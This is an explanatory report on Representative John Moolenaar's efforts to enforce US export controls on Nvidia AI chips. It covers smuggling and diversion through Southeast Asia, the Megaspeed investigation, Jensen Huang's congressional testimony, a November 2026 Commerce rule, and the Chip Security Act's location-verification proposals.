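# John Moolenaar on AI chip smuggling, location verification and export control enforcement

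## John Moolenaar's role and the rules he wants enforced

John Moolenaar, a Republican US representative from Michigan, chairs the House Select Committee on China, which covers strategic competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training and running AI. Moolenaar supports those restrictions but argues that they fail unless the government checks where the chips end up.

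Moolenaar entered Congress in January 2015, after serving in both chambers of Michigan's legislature. On 25 March 2024, Speaker Johnson's office (2024) announced that Mike Johnson had appointed him chair of the China committee, to take over when its chair, Wisconsin Republican Mike Gallagher, departed. Gallagher left in late April. Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm* (2024) reported that the handover came just after a major victory for the panel, the bill to force the sale of TikTok.

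### What the committee can do

The House created the Select Committee on China in 2023 to assess threats from China's government and propose responses. Its members investigate, publish reports, write to companies and agencies, and question witnesses at hearings. At a hearing on manufacturing on 20 November 2026, Moolenaar said that China had overtaken the United States in most of the industries that matter to American security (House Select Committee on China, *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*, 2026).

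The select committee cannot advance legislation. A House bill normally goes first to a standing committee with jurisdiction over its subject, which amends it and votes on it in a markup before it reaches the floor. Export controls belong mainly to the Foreign Affairs Committee. Moolenaar can sponsor a bill, but others have to advance it. Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* (2026), call the lack of jurisdiction a fair criticism. They also think this has freed the committee to look at China policy as a whole and to give other committees a head start, for instance on rules for American investment in China.

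Moolenaar will lose the chair as a result of the November 2026 elections, but he appears to have kept his seat. Democrats won the House by flipping more than two dozen Republican districts, according to CBS News' *All the House districts that flipped in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), and the majority party holds the chairs. In Michigan they won nine of 13 districts and flipped three, according to CBS News' *Michigan Democrats flip three U.S. House seats in 2026 midterm* (2026). Those three were the 4th (Dwyer, 2026, *Sean McCann defeats incumbent Congressman Bill Huizenga in 4th District*), the 7th (Michigan Public, 2026, *Will Lawrence defeats Tom Barrett in Michigan's 7th Congressional District*) and the 10th (Bhatt, 2026, *Christina Hines defeats Mike Bouchard in Michigan's 10th Congressional District*). Moolenaar represents the 2nd, where the incumbent was still waiting in August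 to learn his Democratic opponent, according to News From The States' *Election Day 2026* (2026). He was therefore running, and the fact that the district did not flip implies that he won. Huizenga, who lost the 4th District, is the sponsor of the Chip Security Act, the location-checking bill that Moolenaar backs.

The Democratic majority will decide whether to renew the House Select Committee on China when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Moolenaar asked for its renewal within a week of the election. In the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026), he called the next two years "a critical period", citing competition over AI and Chinese pressure on American allies. Doshi and Wessel also want the committee renewed, but with more attention to American industry, alliances, human rights and workable cooperation with Beijing. If it is renewed, Moolenaar could at most lead its Republican minority.

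### What the export rules cover

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Developers link thousands of them to train a model, and need more to run the finished model for users. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips at the centre of this dispute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls. In October 2022 it announced sweeping controls on advanced computing chips, aimed at China because the same hardware that trains a chatbot can also be used for weapons research, intelligence work and surveillance. BIS defines the covered chips mainly by technical performance, so sellers can design chips that fall below the limits, as Nvidia has done repeatedly. It sold the H800 in China after the 2022 rules and the weaker H20 after BIS tightened them in October 2023. In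 April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 too, which could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. The law firm Mintz (2025) described that month's restrictions on Nvidia as the administration's first of the kind.

The House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026) contains excerpts from Moolenaar's November 2026 interview on *Face the Nation*. He said the administration has prohibited the sale of Nvidia's more recent Blackwell and Rubin chip families, and that policy has to "differentiate between types of chips". The dispute is therefore over the most advanced chips and which chips belong in that category.

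"Export control" covers several different instruments, and Moolenaar's proposals touch all of them:

- A **licence** is the government's permission for a controlled export. The exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use, and BIS can approve, refuse or attach conditions. Where BIS refuses as a matter of policy, a licence requirement amounts to a ban.
- The **Entity List** names foreign companies and other bodies that may not receive US-controlled items without a licence. It follows the buyer, so it can catch a Chinese firm's purchases in a country where a chip would otherwise be easy to sell.
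- An **end-use check** is an inspection to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be, and doing what the buyer said they would do.

Each has a weak point. A licence depends on what the exporter knows and declares. The Entity List works only against names that BIS has already identified, so a new company can avoid it. The owner of a server room can move the servers the day after an inspection. Chips are also small relative to their price, which makes them easier to move than most controlled machinery. For years, a Chinese company could also rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing anything, a gap that a Commerce rule of 16 November 2026 addresses.

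### Moolenaar's argument

Pieced together from his public statements, the case runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced chips go a long way towards deciding who leads in AI, and the lead matters for military and economic power.
2. China cannot yet replace American chips with its own.
3. Chinese buyers, with the state behind them, will therefore try to get around the rules.
4. Rules that a determined buyer can get around protect little.

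The conclusion is that the United States has to know where its chips are, and has to act when they go astray.

In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar said that the most advanced American chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the 16 November rule would help protect the US lead in the AI race. In the *Face the Nation* interview, he put more emphasis on the military, calling the chips "crown jewels" and warning against helping China's military industry.

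When Moolenaar and colleagues introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, he accused the CCP of "using shell companies and smuggling networks to divert sensitive U.S. technology" to its military and its surveillance system (House Select Committee on China Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling*, 2025). A shell company here is one with little business of its own that hides the real buyer. By November 2026, his main example of evasion was Megaspeed, a company under investigation over whether its chips reached China illegally, though nobody has proved that they did.

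The claim that China cannot replace American chips gets much less attention. Moolenaar assumes it in his statements of May 2025 and November 2026. Smuggling is some evidence for it, since few people would pay a smuggler for chips if they could buy equally good ones as cheaply at home. But if Chinese factories close the gap, even perfect enforcement will achieve less.

Whether evasion means that a control protects little also depends on how much gets through. A control is still mostly effective if China gets a few percent of the chips it would otherwise have bought, but not if it gets half. Moolenaar tends to describe leaks as failures without saying how large they would have to be for the control to fail.

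He wants the remedy written into statute as well as regulation. A new administration can withdraw its predecessor's rules, and he told *Face the Nation* that only acts of Congress give "certainty for the private sector" and continuity between administrations. He generally presents this as building on President Trump's policies, though in the same interview he asked why Commerce had opposed export controls so firmly.

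### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia argues that selling its chips widely keeps the world building on American technology. Programmers write AI software for those chips using CUDA, Nvidia's own programming platform. Switching to another family of chips takes time and money, so developers who start on Nvidia tend to stay. The company says that if Washington cuts Chinese developers off, they will move to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, whose products will improve with the added revenue and experience. Those suppliers could then sell a complete Chinese alternative to other countries, while Nvidia would lose income that would have paid for research. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure at the Computex trade fair in Taipei in May 2025, and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to about half in four years.

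This is a serious argument, and it bears on the claim that Moolenaar doesn't defend. If restrictions speed up the arrival of a Chinese substitute, they weaken the advantage they are meant to protect. Julia Stoyanovich, director of the NYU Center for Responsible AI, made a related point to a House committee. According to NYU, she said that under this sort of pressure "people figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better".

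The strength of the argument depends on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or of manufacturing capacity. Nvidia's absence helps them if they are short of customers. If they are short of capacity, they will sell every chip they can make whatever Nvidia does, and American sales add to China's total supply. Nvidia's falling market share does not show which shortage they face, because there would be demand for domestic chips in either case.

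The argument is also mostly about which chips to restrict. Someone could accept all of it and still want the remaining restrictions enforced, while its opponents would still have to show that location checks or more inspectors would work. Moolenaar treats what to restrict and how to enforce it as one question because he wants both strict limits and strict enforcement.

### The DeepSeek report of April 2025

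Both wishes already appeared in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the report that began his enforcement agenda. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had startled the American industry in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, published the report on 16 April. They alleged that the company's app sends Americans' data to China, that it censors answers in line with Chinese law, and that DeepSeek very probably built its model by copying the outputs of American ones. Their last main finding was that DeepSeek appeared to run on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips "currently restricted" from export to China.

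The number came from SemiAnalysis, an analytics firm, which estimated that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. The estimate's value as evidence depends a good deal on when each chip model came under export controls.

| Nvidia chip | Estimated number | Licence needed for China since |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 2022 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 2022, around its launch |
| H800 | 10,000 | October 2023 |
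| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 |

Half of the total is H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until the month of the report. The H800s were lawful exports until October 2023, and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, had acquired about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 rules. Only the H100s, a sixth of the estimate, have no obvious lawful route into China, and "access" to them might mean renting chips abroad. DeepSeek's technical paper on V3, the model underlying R1, describes training on 2,048 H800s. The word "currently" in the committee's finding is accurate, but a reader could easily take the finding to mean that DeepSeek broke the law tens of thousands of times.

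Moolenaar's public summary was stronger than the evidence. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), he called DeepSeek's app "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party’s arsenal" and said it had "reportedly used" chips that should never have reached the CCP. The same press release accused Nvidia of complicity for designing a chip to fit a loophole. Designing a product to fall within a legal limit does not breach that limit, so the complaint is about where BIS set it.

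As evidence of smuggling, the committee pointed to Singapore. In January 2022, China supplied about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue and Singapore less than 5 percent. After the controls, their positions reversed, though shipments to Singapore came to under 2 percent of revenue. The committee asked whether Chinese customers were diverting chips that Nvidia had nominally sold there, meaning moving them to a user, place or use that export controls do not allow. The figures justify the question, but they don't show whether diversion occurred, because a company may have ordinary reasons to bill a customer in one country and deliver in another. Singaporean police had also raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors had charged three. The committee described this as a case about illegal exports to DeepSeek, but the charges were for fraud, and the link to Nvidia chips came from press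 reports.

Nvidia replied that it follows the government's directions on exports "to the letter" and that products billed to Singapore go to other places, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China", according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). The article said DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy had not immediately responded. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had also written to Nvidia, asking about customers from 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. They singled out Malaysia and Singapore, asked who was ultimately using the chips, and gave the company two weeks to answer.

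The recommendations have lasted better than the allegations. On chips, the committee asked for:

- more money for BIS, whose budget had not kept up with its duties;
- controls on further chips, with the H20 as the example;
- limits on remote access, meaning the use of American chips over a network without possessing them;
- protection and a share of the penalties for people who report violations;
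- closer scrutiny of exports to places with a high risk of diversion, and more prosecutions;
- location verification on the chip itself, as a condition of any licence to export restricted chips to such places.

It also suggested, more tentatively, that chipmakers might have to track their end users and report on them to BIS. Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, Huizenga and others turned the location idea into the Chip Security Act within a month.

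The House Select Committee on China (2026) returned to DeepSeek on 28 January, when it wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the technical support that Nvidia had given the company. The committee conceded that nothing in the public record at the time had marked DeepSeek as a military contractor, and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary customer. But it now pointed to Chinese military procurement records, which the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had cited in October 2025. If the committee is right about DeepSeek, a careful seller checking an up-to-date list of known military suppliers would still have missed it. That is a better argument for monitoring chips after sale than the original estimate of 60,000.

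## How restricted chips reach China through third countries

A seller can vet its buyer carefully and still lose track of the chips, because they often change hands several times. Nvidia sells many of its processors to server makers, which build them into computers and sell those to distributors, cloud companies and data centres. Each company knows who its own buyer is but usually little about where the chips go next. Moolenaar argues that Chinese buyers exploit this in third countries, where American officials have less reach and where, until November 2026, exporters often needed no licence.

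### Reshipping through Malaysia and Thailand

In the simplest method, the buyer lies about where the servers are going. It names a company in Malaysia or Thailand as the user, then has a freight forwarder send the servers on to China once they arrive. The seller sees a registered company, a delivery address, a stated use and a payment, all of which may be genuine. The seller's checks end at delivery, and nobody is required to tell the seller about the second shipment.

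On 20 November 2025, the Justice Department announced an indictment over chips smuggled to China. In a statement that day from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar called the case "the latest example" of China flouting export controls. The committee cited reports that three Chinese nationals had shipped chips to Thailand and Malaysia for forwarding to China, but prosecutors had charged four people, two of them US citizens. Prosecutors alleged that the group bought chips through a Florida company posing as a property business, got about 400 Nvidia A100 chips into China, and tried to send newer chips before agents stopped them.

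If the allegations are right, the case shows that restricted chips can reach China by this route, but it provides very little evidence of how many do. The A100 dates from 2020, and the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had lawfully bought about 25 times as many A100s as this case involves before the 2022 rules.

### Data centres in Southeast Asia

Chinese developers can use restricted chips remotely by renting computing time from a company in Singapore or Malaysia that buys the servers and installs them in a local data centre. This was generally legal until 16 November 2026 because the controls applied to shipping the hardware, not to using it remotely.

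Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He spoke of companies trying to "evade or outright violate" the controls. The two are different, because a Chinese firm that openly rented chips from a Singaporean company was avoiding the rules without breaking them.

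The arrangement becomes illegal if the cloud company renting out the chips is secretly a Chinese company. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell the covered chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. The seller therefore has to find out who really controls the buyer. A corporate register shows only what the owners filed, and they can file a change of ownership a few days before placing an order. It is also illegal to install the servers in Malaysia, pass an inspection, and then truck them to a port for shipment to China. Sellers have trouble telling these cases apart because each buyer looks like a new cloud company in Southeast Asia with a large order.

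### Front companies at the foundry

Chinese companies can also have their designs manufactured abroad. Foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan, the largest, and Samsung make chips that other companies have designed. US rules bar Huawei from ordering advanced chips from these foundries, but a front company can submit Huawei's design as its own. The foundry receives a technical file and the customer's account of what the chip is for. It can measure the design, but it can't easily tell who will end up with the finished dies, the bare pieces of silicon that another firm later packages.

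Restricted chips have apparently reached China through third countries on a large scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, chips that TSMC made for the Chinese company Sophgo turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. The Biden administration responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries to identify their end customers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

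Moolenaar's letter of August 2026 asked the government to enforce it. He argued that the announcement had "created ambiguity" about whether a foundry could skip the checks when exporting unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China. He also wrote that Huawei had used Sophgo as a front to get "millions of controlled Ascend logic dies" from TSMC. Location checks on Nvidia's products would not have detected these dies. If his figure is right, they may outnumber all smuggled Nvidia chips, though each Ascend die is less powerful than a current Nvidia chip.

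### How many chips

Nobody has published an official count of smuggled chips. The best-known outside estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which concluded in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate relies on press reports and other public evidence of the trade, and it predates most of what is now public about Megaspeed.

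The hearings of December 2026 did not narrow the range. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, technology analyst Chris McGuire wrote that the hearings' most important task was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, but that Huang "could not, or would not" provide the number.

### Megaspeed

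The largest known case of suspected diversion involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia.

In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments did not say what the inspectors had found, and they referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Commerce has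 since moved to add Megaspeed to the Entity List.

Megaspeed's history comes from press reports. McGuire, citing the New York Times, says that a holding company belonging to Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly incorporated Singaporean entity in November 2023. Three weeks earlier, Commerce had extended its controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, then committed to being its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, Singaporean.

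A careful seller should have asked about the timing and Megaspeed's thin finances, but none of this proves that the company was a Chinese front. New cloud companies often borrow heavily against one large customer's contract, and renting to Alibaba was generally legal.

The size of the purchases is only roughly known. Jensen Huang put Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed at "a few billion dollars", according to *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell family, in November 2025 alone. They were worth about $787 million, according to *Jensen Huang Said “I Don’t Recall” for 12 Hours* (Coleman, 2026), a personal newsletter that relays the finding. At that price, about $45,000 a chip, $3 billion would buy some 67,000 chips, or nearly half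 of the think tank's median for all smuggling in 2024. Nobody has shown how many of the chips Megaspeed bought left Malaysia, but the number could change the national estimate considerably.

The November shipment is also odd because Nvidia had supposedly stopped selling to Megaspeed by then. The government dates the "no sell" listing to June 2025. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House investigators that he had directed the company in October to block sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Nvidia may have taken two separate steps, but that isn't stated in either account.

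The most likely explanation is that other companies kept supplying Megaspeed. McGuire names Aivres as a possible source. Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. Teter described a similar weakness in a later sales ban. Nvidia has refused since November to sell to companies linked to Alice Huang, but it may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the ban. He also said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

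Whether anyone broke the law depends on who controlled Megaspeed and where the chips went. The position before the rule of 16 November 2026 was roughly this:

| If Megaspeed was... | and the chips... | then |
|---|---|---|
| genuinely Singaporean | stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to rent | the business was generally legal |
| a Chinese company behind a Singaporean front | stayed in Southeast Asia | the sales needed a licence |
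| owned by anyone at all | went on to China without a licence | the transfer was illegal |

US officials believe the chips went to China in violation of export controls, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally. US officials also suspect that Alice Huang, who has since left the company, has links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this.

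Nvidia's denial covers only its own sales and what it believed about its customers. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would do so. He added that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Both statements could be true even if thousands of chips reached China through a server maker.

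### What Huang told Congress

On 12 November 2026 Moolenaar wrote to Jensen Huang, Teter and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, asking them to appear before Congress. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Rick Crawford, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, also signed the letter. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), the three said they needed to know "the full extent" of the risk to national security. They also used the case to urge Congress to attach four export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. Huang had resigned as chief executive by then. Nvidia's board reinstated him within days, after President Trump and Vice President Vance encouraged it to.

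House members questioned Huang under oath for nearly 11 hours on 1 December, and Mast and Moolenaar published the 253-page transcript three days later. By the count in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. The totals are less informative than the subjects. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the committee listed what he could not say about Megaspeed:

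- how many chips Nvidia had sold it, and for how much;
- whether it had subsidiaries;
- what checks Nvidia had made on the company or on Alice Huang;
- why Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

The committee overstates the point about revenue, since Huang did offer a figure of a "few billion dollars". The missing answer about checks is more serious because it would help show whether Nvidia missed the warning signs or ignored them. Huang repeatedly said that compliance and customer checks were Teter's responsibility. He had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but did not recall the details. According to the committee's index to the transcript, he routinely deletes his messages, so investigators may have to rely on other people's records.

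Huang has changed his position on whether smuggling happens. In 2025, when he was not under oath, he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In the interview he would not repeat that. He said he had seen reports of smuggling, did not deny them, and considered it a "complex problem". Two days later, he told Scott in the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). When senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, McGuire found his answers evasive. Huang also maintained that he could not be held accountable for whom Nvidia's customers sold to.

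On the day of Jensen Huang's transcribed interview, Moolenaar said in a statement from the House Select Committee on China that Huang was "very naive" about China and that Nvidia did not take national security seriously. He also welcomed signs that, in his view, Huang had stopped calling smuggling "fake news" and had begun to moderate his opposition to bills against it. The committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) gives some support for this view. In it, the chairmen highlight a passage in which Huang accepts the need to combat smuggling and to have strong licensing rules. Huang has not changed his mind about which chips to sell, however. According to the Foreign Affairs index, he answered that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America.

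By 4 December Moolenaar and Mast were accusing Huang of "a willful blindness to his role in our national security", a harsher charge than naivety. American export rules treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as a form of knowledge, so a seller who chose not to look can be liable where one who was fooled might not be. The chairmen were describing Huang's general attitude and did not accuse him of a crime. The public evidence so far is consistent with either naivety or willful blindness.

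### The rule of 16 November 2026

Commerce issued its new rule on the same day as the joint statement about Megaspeed. The rule addresses all the routes that Moolenaar had complained about, and McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls it a positive step.

To counter reshipping, the rule requires a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Exporters can no longer decide for themselves that a shipment to a Singaporean address needs no permission. BIS officials can compare applications from different sellers, and they would have reviewed Megaspeed's purchases at the start. But a buyer who deceives the seller can deceive BIS with the same documents, and smugglers can move to countries not on the list.

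Commerce prohibited Chinese customers from renting large quantities of the chips they may not buy, a practice that had been legal. The ban matters most for companies like Alibaba that want thousands of chips at once. Smaller rentals remain possible. A developer might try to divide a large order among several providers or rent through a shell company, and the evidence would be in the records of cloud companies abroad.

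The rule also reimposes the foundry restrictions to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC or Samsung. This is largely what Moolenaar had asked for in August. The restrictions had existed since January 2025, but Commerce was not fully enforcing them.

The clearest remaining gap is that American companies can sell AI chips without a licence to a Chinese-owned firm in the United States, such as Aivres, because a domestic sale is not an export. Aivres now needs a licence to ship servers to Singapore, as any other exporter would, but if it ships them to a country outside the list of destinations that require one, BIS may never see the transaction.

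Another gap concerns chips that Washington allows into China. Teter told House investigators that in early 2026 Kessler had sent him draft security conditions for selling the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, to Chinese customers. Teter passed the draft to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, which suggested edits. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Chinese companies also wanted Nvidia to route sales through two firms that press reports describe as fronts. Asked about reports that these might be smuggling operations, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Preventing it matters if the aim is to keep chips from the Chinese military, because a lawful civilian buyer could pass them on inside China.

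A licence requirement also cannot bring back chips that have already left. McGuire wants investigators to go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

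## The Chip Security Act and location verification

The rule of 16 November lets officials examine a sale before the chips leave the country, but a licence doesn't show where the chips are a year later. Moolenaar's main answer to that problem is the Chip Security Act, under which Commerce would require checks on advanced chips after export. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), led by Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, dates from 8 May 2025. Huizenga introduced the House bill, H.R. 3447, a week later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists Moolenaar among seven original cosponsors. Including Huizenga, the sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats.

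The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Moolenaar said it would "make it harder to steal from us" and would serve the administration's AI Action Plan through location checks and by "denying our adversaries access to computing power". He overstated what the approved version would do, since Commerce could choose inspections over electronic location checks, and a check that finds a smuggled chip in China does not stop it from working.

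### How the bill changed

In the bill, a "chip security mechanism" is a technical or physical safeguard that Commerce could require. The original wording is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* of May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticises the main clauses of the committee's version.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | within 180 days of enactment | within one year |
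| What an exported chip needs | location verification | any mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern" |
| Duty to report | licence holders report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | companies report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip |
| Study of further safeguards | due within one year | due within two years |
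| After the study | Commerce must require the safeguards it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The change in what a chip needs matters most. Under the committee's version, Commerce can choose from a menu:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations, in which a trusted company that controls the chips confirms that it can account for all of them;
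- ping-based location verification, which estimates a chip's distance from the time it takes to answer a message;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce finds convincing.

Commerce could therefore carry out the Act with inspections alone. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the bill the same way, as "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers". In *UNANIMOUS*, Huizenga described his bill as requiring manufacturers to adopt "technical security measures", which is stricter than the bill's wording. The bill's flexibility may have helped it pass the committee 42–0.

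Most of the loosening happened early. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives already listed audits, certifications and pings as options, and an August amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) had the one-year deadline. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga says only that the bill benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the administration.

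The March text strengthened the reporting duty in one respect. Under the original text, a company that never looked for its chips would have had little to report. Under the March text, it would have to report a chip that did not respond, once it had had a reasonable time to check or repair the equipment. But the duty also became narrower. It originally covered any location other than the one in the licence application, while the March text focuses on destinations of concern, chiefly countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, so a server moved from Malaysia to Thailand might never be reported.

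Huizenga offered another version in June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Commerce "may" include the reporting duty in its final rule, whereas the March text made it compulsory. Commerce would first have 210 days to study the options. It could also waive any requirement if it found all three of the following: the checks unduly burdened American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and they left American companies facing a large enough supply of foreign chips that were outside the scheme and that other export control powers could not deal with. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before any waiver.

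The June version does not cover every route to China. It exempts foundries that only manufacture other companies' designs, so it would not have covered Huawei's alleged use of Sophgo to order dies from TSMC. It also exempts chips inside the United States, though it applies to exports whether or not the seller needs a licence. Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips in the United States without a licence, but the chips would need a security mechanism when it shipped them to any other country.

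### How a ping limits where a chip can be

A ping is a short message that asks for an immediate reply. Location verification adds a digital signature, so that the server knows which chip has answered:

1. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted "landmark" server, whose own location is known, can recognise signatures made with that key.
2. The server sends the chip a fresh random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
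3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. It could not have prepared the reply earlier because it did not know the number.
4. The server checks the signature and stops the clock.
5. The server works out how far away the chip could be, given that no signal travels faster than light.

The distance between the server and the chip is at most half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of the signal. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within about 400 km. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there. A reply from Beijing would take about 45 milliseconds through fibre, and 30 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

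The same reasoning can rule out the rest of China. Hainan, the island province in the far south, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A faster reply therefore rules out practically every place in China where someone might build a data centre.

A slow reply is much less informative, because cables rarely run straight, and busy networks and the chip's own processing add delay. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance, so the test may be unable to rule out Beijing for a chip in Singapore on a congested connection. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. Using several servers in different cities can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

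The usefulness of location verification depends on geography. Singapore is far enough from China to leave a wide margin. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need to receive a reply within about a millisecond to confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles corresponds to a third of a millisecond, which leaves very little room for network delay.

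### What the method cannot show

Even at its most accurate, a ping cannot give an address. In the Singapore example, the 400 km circle also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so a ping could not show whether the chip had crossed into Malaysia. This is less of a problem under the March text than under the original, because Commerce would mainly need to know that the chip was not in China.

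A ping also does not show who is using the chip. Processors that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every test, since they are where they should be. Commerce has to control this kind of remote access through its rules on cloud companies. Location checks would not reveal a buyer's real owners either.

Investigators are now trying to work out from company records whether Megaspeed's chips remained in Southeast Asia. Regular pings could have shown this, but not whether Megaspeed was a Chinese front. The Act would also do little about the chips Megaspeed already has, unless someone moves or resells them.

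A disconnected chip cannot reply to a ping. It may be in a Chinese data centre, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet. A missing reply is still useful if somebody has to explain it. If a warehouse full of chips stops replying on the same day, BIS would have good reason to send an inspector, though it would need the staff to do so. The June text makes the reporting duty optional, which is a serious weakness because Commerce could require pings without requiring anyone to tell it when they fail.

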